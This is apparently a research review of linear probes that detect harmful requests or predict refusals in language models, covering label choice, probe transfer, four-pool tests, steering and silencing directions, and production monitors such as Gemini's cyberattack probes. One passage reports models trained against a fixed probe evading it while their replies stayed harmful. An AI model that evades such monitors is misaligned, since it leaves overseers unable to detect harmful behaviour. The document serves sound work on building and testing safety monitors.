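Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their chat versions, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. They examined separately what the attention step and the MLP add to the residual stream at each layer. To measure harm, they trained probes on these additions with harm labels. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream h at each point into a score z for every token in the vocabulary and computed

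R(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

where r runs over tokens typical of refusals and c over tokens typical of compliance. The change in R when a layer adds its result shows how far that step pushes the model towards refusing. They averaged this change over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so a step that promoted refusal equally for all prompts would score zero.

After post-training, the probes were not systematically better at detecting harm, but the MLPs' push towards refusing harmful prompts was stronger in all 18 pairs. This push also moved towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers typically supplied 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions in the base models and 64% in the chat models.

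Part of this difference could come from the chat template, which only the chat models received. Weng and colleagues checked six pairs using the same input and token position, and the increase persisted in all of them, although the exact layers varied. This is good evidence that post-training mostly adds a response to a distinction already present in the base model. A probe could therefore be trained on harm labels before the model had learned to refuse anything, when almost no prompts would be labeled as refused.

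Ai2 releases checkpoints of its OLMo models, which are copies saved during training, so researchers can track how refusals change during training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested OLMo checkpoints on a selection of AdvBench prompts. The base model refused hardly any of them, while all four later checkpoints refused nearly all. Most refusal labels for those prompts would therefore switch from 0 to 1 in the first stage of post-training and stay at 1.

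Labels for other prompts can switch back. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that a later stage of OLMo 3 7B's training, which uses preferences between pairs of replies, raised the model's compliance with harmful roleplay requests from 39.3% to 70.0%. At least three in ten of those requests would therefore lose a refusal label between the two stages. A developer who checked only AdvBench could easily miss this change.

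Reblitz-Richardson tracked moral content and refusal across 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The directions that separated moral from neutral text had almost settled by the end of pretraining. The first stage of post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them unchanged. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model, about twice the level of a matched random comparison. The cosine never rose above that value over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints.

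This is indirect evidence about harm probes, because moral content is not the same as the harmfulness of a request. A probe for moral content was also 100% accurate at every state, including the earliest, which suggests that the moral and neutral texts differed in obvious ways.

In an exploratory post, Maruyama and Pace tried to trace harmfulness through training by computing harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints of the same model. They used harmful prompts from seven categories of BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca. The AUROC was about 0.9 or higher even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. These high early scores came largely from vocabulary, because when they had a language model reword the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 and recovered only later in training.

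Maruyama and Pace then applied each direction to the other checkpoints. Directions from the first 10,000 training steps worked during pretraining but did much worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked on nearly all later checkpoints, including the final chat model. Some of this apparent transfer comes from word cues, because the test used the original wording and even the untrained model's direction eventually scored well on later checkpoints. Directions from later in pretraining could also modestly change the final model's refusal rate, which the earliest ones could not do reliably. This is stronger evidence that a reusable harm signal forms well before the model learns to refuse.

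### Carrying labels and probes to another model

Reusing refusal labels would save the work of running a new model on every prompt. Similar refusal rates don't make this safe. If two models refuse shares a and b of the same prompts, the share on which their labels differ is between

|a − b| and min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

Without a safety prompt, Orca 2 refused 46% of the 100 harmful requests and OpenChat 3.5 refused 33%, so their labels differ on at least 13 requests and at most 79. Models that share a training recipe agree more closely, but still imperfectly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares small models with the same post-training recipe and reports that their vulnerability to individual prompts correlated at 0.81 to 0.95.

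Old refusal labels are therefore unsuitable for predicting a new model's behaviour, unless someone first checks them on a sample of its replies. For detecting harm, however, another model's refusals can be better labels than the probed model's own. On the 200 requests that Zheng and colleagues wrote, Llama 2 complied with none of the harmful ones and refused 4% of the harmless ones, so its refusals match the dataset labels on 98% of the requests. OpenChat 3.5 refused none of the harmless requests, but it complied at least once with 67 of the harmful ones, so its own labels could match on as few as 66.5%. Llama 2's labels would therefore be better than OpenChat's own for building a harm probe for OpenChat.

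Borrowing Llama 2's refusals in this way makes Llama 2 the dataset's annotator, so the labels contain its mistakes instead of OpenChat's. Llama 2 would make more mistakes with Meta's safety prompt, and probably also on harmless requests that nobody had filtered.

Moving the trained probe itself is riskier than moving its labels, since a new version may represent the same distinction along a different direction. Llorente-Saguer took the harm direction from each base model and applied it to the chat model of the same family. The table compares it with the chat model's own direction:

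| Family | Angle between the directions | AUROC, base direction | AUROC, own direction | Harm caught at 1% false positives, base direction | Harm caught at 1% false positives, own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 | 17.5% | 75.1% |

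Three of the four transfers worked well. Gemma's AUROC was still fairly high, but at a 1% false alarm rate, a monitor using the transferred direction would have caught less than a quarter as many harmful requests as one using a new direction. Transfer from the chat models to the versions without refusals was easier, lowering AUROC by at most 0.003.

Training a model against a probe can make the probe fail more thoroughly. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models evaded a fixed probe. The activations for both harmful and benign replies shifted until the harmful ones scored below the probe's original threshold, though those replies were still harmful. For the models trained against a single linear probe, fitting a new probe to the same annotated examples restored the AUROC to between 0.87 and 0.90.

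A developer can therefore reuse harm labels after a model update by running the labelled prompts through the new model, refitting the probe and choosing a new threshold. Refusal labels are harder to update. Keeping the old ones preserves the earlier model's policy, including its mistakes, while collecting new ones trains the probe to classify as harmless every harmful request that the updated model has started to answer.

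## Tests that show what a probe has learned

Harm labels and refusal labels differ only on harmful prompts the model answered and benign prompts it refused. The simplest test of a probe is therefore to score it separately on refused harmful prompts, answered harmful prompts, refused benign prompts and answered benign prompts.

### Scoring all four pools

In this invented example, a researcher collects 100 prompts for each pool and counts how many the probe flags:

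| Pool | Flagged | Correct if the target is harm | Correct if the target is refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Answered harmful | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Refused benign | 85 | 15 | 85 |
| Answered benign | 5 | 95 | 95 |

The probe classifies harm correctly on 225 of the 400 prompts (56.25%) and refusal correctly on 355 (88.75%). It mainly detects refusal, and its accuracy on harm is little better than chance. A researcher who tested only harmful prompts that the model refused and benign prompts that it answered would measure 95% accuracy for both targets, and could not tell which one the probe mainly detects.

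Ordinary test sets hide most of the difference too. With pools of 460, 40, 40 and 460 prompts, in the order of the table, and the same flag rates, the probe is 88.8% accurate on harm and 94.0% on refusal. On any prompt where the labels disagree, the probe must match exactly one of them. If the labels disagree on a share d of the prompts, and the probe sides with refusal on a share q of those, then

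accuracy on refusal − accuracy on harm = d(2q − 1)

Here q is 0.825 in both test sets, but d falls from 0.5 to 0.08, so the gap shrinks from 32.5 points to 5.2. Calculating a separate flag rate for each pool avoids this problem. Even 40 answered harmful prompts are enough to distinguish a flag rate of 20% from one of 95%, since the standard error is about 6 points.

The pools have to reflect how the model behaves in use. Zhao and colleagues found some of their answered harmful prompts by leaving out the template's closing tokens. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated this step on 18 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* and found it mostly made the replies incoherent, without increasing compliance. For Llama 3 8B, the pool of supposedly answered harmful prompts grew from 39 to 226, but the model had not really answered most of the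 added prompts.

A low flag rate on answered harmful prompts also has more than one explanation. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sorted harmful requests by how bluntly they were worded. At every level of bluntness, each monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. Among the most mildly worded requests, Latent Guard caught 66% of the refused ones and 24% of the answered ones, at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts. A refusal detector would produce this gap, but so would a harm detector if the model tends to answer requests that are less harmful or better disguised.

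### Twin probes

A more controlled test is to train two probes on the same activations, one with dataset labels and the other with refusal labels. The prompts, layer, training method and split stay the same. Repeating this at the last instruction token and the last template token gives four probes. The training set must include prompts on which the labels disagree, because otherwise the two probes in each pair are identical.

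The researcher then compares the twins on held-out prompts where the harm and refusal labels disagree. On these prompts, a probe that scores an AUROC of 0.8 for harm scores 0.2 for refusal. If both twins score 0.8 for harm, the choice of labels made little difference at that token. If the refusal twin scores 0.2 for harm, it learned to reproduce the model's mistakes.

*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trained a refusal probe and a harmfulness probe on the same reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The refusal probe was trained on 5,234 replies that a language model had judged. The harmfulness probe, which was 91% accurate, used the same prompt datasets plus harmful replies from a model that doesn't refuse. The two probes had different training data as well as different labels, so either could explain a difference between them.

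Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar came closer to a twin comparison, with 15 chat models and 38 ways of reading their activations. They also dealt with the problem of disguised requests, by using prompts on which two models disagree. Take all the prompts that exactly one of models A and B refused. Let π_A be the AUROC with which the score from A's activations predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and π_B the equivalent for B. The test statistic is

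Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both scores reflect only how harmful a prompt looks and rank the prompts identically, Π is 0. For example, if π_A is 0.7, π_B must be 0.3, because B refused exactly the prompts that A answered. If each score follows its own model's decisions, both AUROCs are above 0.5 and Π is positive. For comparison, Π was 0.49 when each model's score was its own probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word.

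These are the results for harmful and harmless requests in reworded versions that disguise which is which:

| Method | Π at the last instruction token | Π at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal directions | 0.05–0.15 | 0.44–0.48 |
| Latent Guard, filtered labels, 100 prompts per class | 0.05–0.15 | 0.42 |
| Trained probes, dataset labels, 500 or 2,000 prompts per class | 0.05–0.15 | 0.12–0.18 |

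The choice of labels mattered a lot at the last template token but hardly mattered at the last instruction token, where no method closely followed the model's own refusals. These results, from many more models than Zhao and colleagues studied, support the predictions drawn earlier from their work.

One harmless request, for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay, shows the difference between the tokens. Llama 3 8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it at the last instruction token, presumably because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused it, and with that model Latent Guard flagged it only at the last template token, repeating the model's mistake.

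The table still doesn't isolate the effect of labels. Three of the four refusal directions came from the model's own refusals, but they were computed from averages, while the probes in the last row were fitted by an optimiser. The number of examples also mattered. At the last template token, probes trained on dataset labels had a Π of about 0.25 with 100 prompts per class and 0.12 with 2,000. A probe trained at that token on a few hundred harm labels may therefore still depend partly on refusal.

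The probes weren't good at finding harm, even though they were independent of refusal. The models refused 32% of the reworded harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. With thresholds set to give as many false alarms as the refusals did, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts at the last instruction token and 44% at the last template token. A linear probe trained on 2,000 harm labels per class caught 31.5% at the last instruction token, about as many as a text-only classifier trained on the same prompts (32.7%).

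Much of the 44%, which looks like a clear improvement on the model's refusals, may come from errors in the refusal labels. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases. They audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals that were worded differently. Anyone who uses the four pools to claim that a probe catches harmful prompts the model misses should first have a judge read the full replies.

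### Detecting, steering and silencing

None of these scores show whether the model uses what a probe reads. A forum study that an independent researcher published in April 2026 separates three things one can do with a direction r of length 1:

- detect a behaviour, by scoring activations h with h · r
- steer the model, by replacing h with h − αr for increasing values of α
- silence the behaviour, by replacing h with h − (h · r)r

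Steering pushes every activation along r by a chosen amount, and a large enough push may change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Silencing removes only the component along r that the activations already contain, so the behaviour should become less common if it depends on that component.

The researcher tested directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering worked in every case. The study also claims detection AUROCs of at least 0.91 throughout, though its own results list 0.49, about chance, for one Mistral direction. Silencing was much less reliable:

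| Model and behaviour | Difference-in-means direction | Logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Silenced | Silenced |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Refusals rose by 3 points | Silenced |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Silenced | No effect |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, refusal | Not silenced | Not silenced at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The Gemma result probably occurred because a difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two classes, such as sentence length or formality. The researcher removed the largest source of variation within the classes and recomputed the direction. Silencing the new direction cut Gemma's refusals by 17 points.

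The study proposes a rule that uses the cosine between the two versions of the direction to choose between them. The rule handled all 22 test cases correctly, but the researcher had chosen its threshold of 0.80 on those same cases. The study also covers only a few models and two behaviours, and later layers could rebuild a signal that an earlier layer has lost.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) raises a more basic objection to silencing. Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no fact in two coordinates and the probe reads only the first. Deleting that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read the fact from the second. Whether the model's behaviour changes depends on which copy it uses, so neither a change nor the lack of one shows whether the model needs the fact. Jiang found that new probes matched the original accuracy after such deletions in small models trained on tasks such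 as tracking whether a sequence has an odd number of ones.

Jiang instead removes one probe direction after another until new probes stop working, then compares the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 4%. By this measure, failing to stop Mistral from refusing is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

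Removing the direction found by a weak probe may also have no effect on the model's behavior. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined directions for a model's tendency to give in to a user. One direction scored 0.632, significantly better than chance, and another scored 0.710, but removing either changed nothing. Removing a third, which scored 0.778, made the model give in 4.8 percentage points less often.

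Even if deleting a probe's direction stops the model from refusing, that would not show that the probe detects harmfulness. If a judgement of harm leads to a decision to refuse, deleting the representation of either should reduce refusals. A direction that represents only the decision should pass this test most easily, because the decision is closer to the behaviour. Researchers therefore have to measure the direction's effect on something other than refusal. The reply-inversion task does this by measuring its effect on the model's answers about whether a request is harmful.

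A monitor can be useful without passing a causal test. Llorente-Saguer notes that the recovered harm direction depends on how one extracts the activations, and that good detection does not show which feature the model uses. Such a direction could still flag harmful requests, as long as it correlates with harmfulness in the requests the monitor receives.

### An analysis its researchers withdrew

All these tests need held-out prompts, and it is easy to choose unsuitable ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, replaced letters in requests with Cyrillic lookalikes and told four models that the text was encoded. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones on similar themes in plain text, but 99% of each when they were encoded. Refusal labels from the encoded requests would therefore contain almost no information about harm.

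To test whether the models still represented harm in the encoded requests, the researchers fitted a harm direction to activations from the plain-text requests and applied it, unchanged, to the encoded ones. It separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly in all four models, which seemed to show that the models still recognised harm but had stopped acting on it.

But the researchers had fitted the direction on the original version of every encoded request. Where a model can decode the requests, the two versions have similar activations, so the direction could be matching individual requests instead of detecting harm. When the researchers fitted the directions without the tested requests, the scores fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, lower than the directions' scores on new plain-text requests. They withdrew the result and left open whether the encoding damages the harm signal or the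 model just doesn't use it.

Shuffling the labels, a common check, had not exposed the error because it tests whether a score is better than chance, and a probe that recognises familiar requests can score better than chance. The same problem could affect any test that compares paraphrases, translations or jailbroken versions of a prompt, so all versions of one request belong on the same side of the train-test split.

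The harmful requests were also longer, averaging 86 characters against 74 for the harmless ones. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654, so a probe could score in the low 0.6s on these data without having learned anything about harm.

### How SafeSwitch combines two labels

Some systems avoid choosing between the labels by using both. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built SafeSwitch, which predicts whether a model is about to give a harmful reply. It has one probe for whether the instruction is unsafe and another for whether the model will comply, and multiplies their outputs:

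p(harmful reply) = p(unsafe instruction) × p(compliance)

With invented values, a harmful request that the model will probably refuse might score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and one that it will probably answer might score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A benign request that it will answer might score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Only the harmful requests that the model answers get a high score, and a perfect refusal predictor would miss all of them.

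The first probe's labels mark each instruction as safe or unsafe according to its source. The unsafe instructions are from SORRY-Bench, and the safe ones are GPT-4 rewrites of them plus questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. GPT-4 kept each sentence's structure and replaced the harmful words, so a request about poisoning a neighbour's dog became one about desserts for a party. The second probe's labels record whether the model complied.

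On Llama 3.1 8B, the combined probe beat a single probe trained directly on harmful replies by at least four F1 points, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Letting the model write a few tokens first improved the compliance probe but made the instruction probe much worse, which is further evidence that predicting the two labels requires different activations.

When the combined score exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch changes the model's output layer to favour refusal. Llama's compliance with SORRY-Bench requests fell from 58.1% to 6.6%. Training on the same benchmark contributed to that drop, and compliance was 29.6% when the refusal layer was trained only on other prompts. The model's score on safe requests that might look harmful also fell, from 73.5 to 62.5.

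The rewrites removed sentence structure as a clue, but not vocabulary. Han and colleagues list a question about killing a mosquito among the false alarms, which is similar to the Python example. *Before the Last Token* tested similar probes and found that they caught most harmful requests in plain form but missed many of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. Both probes still need varied prompts, even with good labels.

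### Where the labels for Gemini's probes come from

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. According to the paper, its findings informed probes now in use. The probes do not use Gemini's refusals as labels. They are needed because training a model to refuse is not reliable enough, and labels that copied its refusals would repeat the mistakes the probes are meant to catch.

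| Data | Label | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests | Harmful | Cybersecurity experts |
| Short security questions that resemble attacks | Benign | Cybersecurity experts |
| Conversations that turn malicious, or only seem about to | Harmful or benign | The way the developers generated them |
| Ordinary chat and coding requests | Benign | The source of the data |

The second row is the most useful for avoiding a probe that only detects wording. One of its questions is how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. The question uses attack vocabulary, but a student or defender might well ask it. Labelling ordinary traffic by its source is less careful because any attacks in it would be labelled benign, though these should be rare.

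Gemini's replies matter at only one point, during testing. The researchers had a model hide attack requests inside stories, which could have made some requests harmless, so they used an automatic rater to check that Gemini's reply was harmful. Unlike a refusal label, this check measures the reply's content.

Kramár and colleagues report error rates separately for each kind of data. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests and 6.7% of the security questions that resemble attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of those hidden in stories. Because attacks are rare, they weighted a false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a rate of missed attacks when choosing the threshold. The main results do not separate attacks that Gemini would refuse from those it would answer, so they don't show how much protection the probes add to the model's own refusals.

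### Choosing a label

| Purpose of the probe | Labels | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the model will refuse | Refusal labels, graded where close decisions matter | Accuracy on new refusals, compared with a text-only baseline |
| Find or correct over-refusal | Refusal labels on benign prompts | Whether it ranks refused benign prompts above answered ones |
| Detect harmful requests | Dataset labels, with all four pools in training | Flag rates on answered harmful and refused benign prompts |
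| Predict harmful replies | A dataset label for the request and a behaviour label for the reply | Flag rate on requests that really drew harmful help |

The last template token is a sensible place to start for predicting refusal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar recommend using the difference between class averages at that token as an early, low-compute estimate of whether a model will refuse, provided developers describe it as a refusal estimate. For harm detection, a probe at the last instruction token is more independent of refusal, but it may need thousands of labelled prompts to match a good text classifier.

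If a deployment has its own policy, annotators should apply that policy instead of a general idea of harm. Refusals under the developer's system prompt can replace their labels only after someone has checked a sample of both refused and answered requests.

A team with little money for annotation can still use refusals to decide which prompts people should check. In the invented set with pools of 460, 40, 40 and 460 prompts, the dataset and refusal labels disagree on only 80 of the 1,000. Checking those 80 would take little time and would often reveal a mistake in the dataset or by the model. A random sample of the other 920 is also worth checking, since both labels can be wrong together. Keeping both labels for each prompt makes the four-pool test possible at no extra cost.
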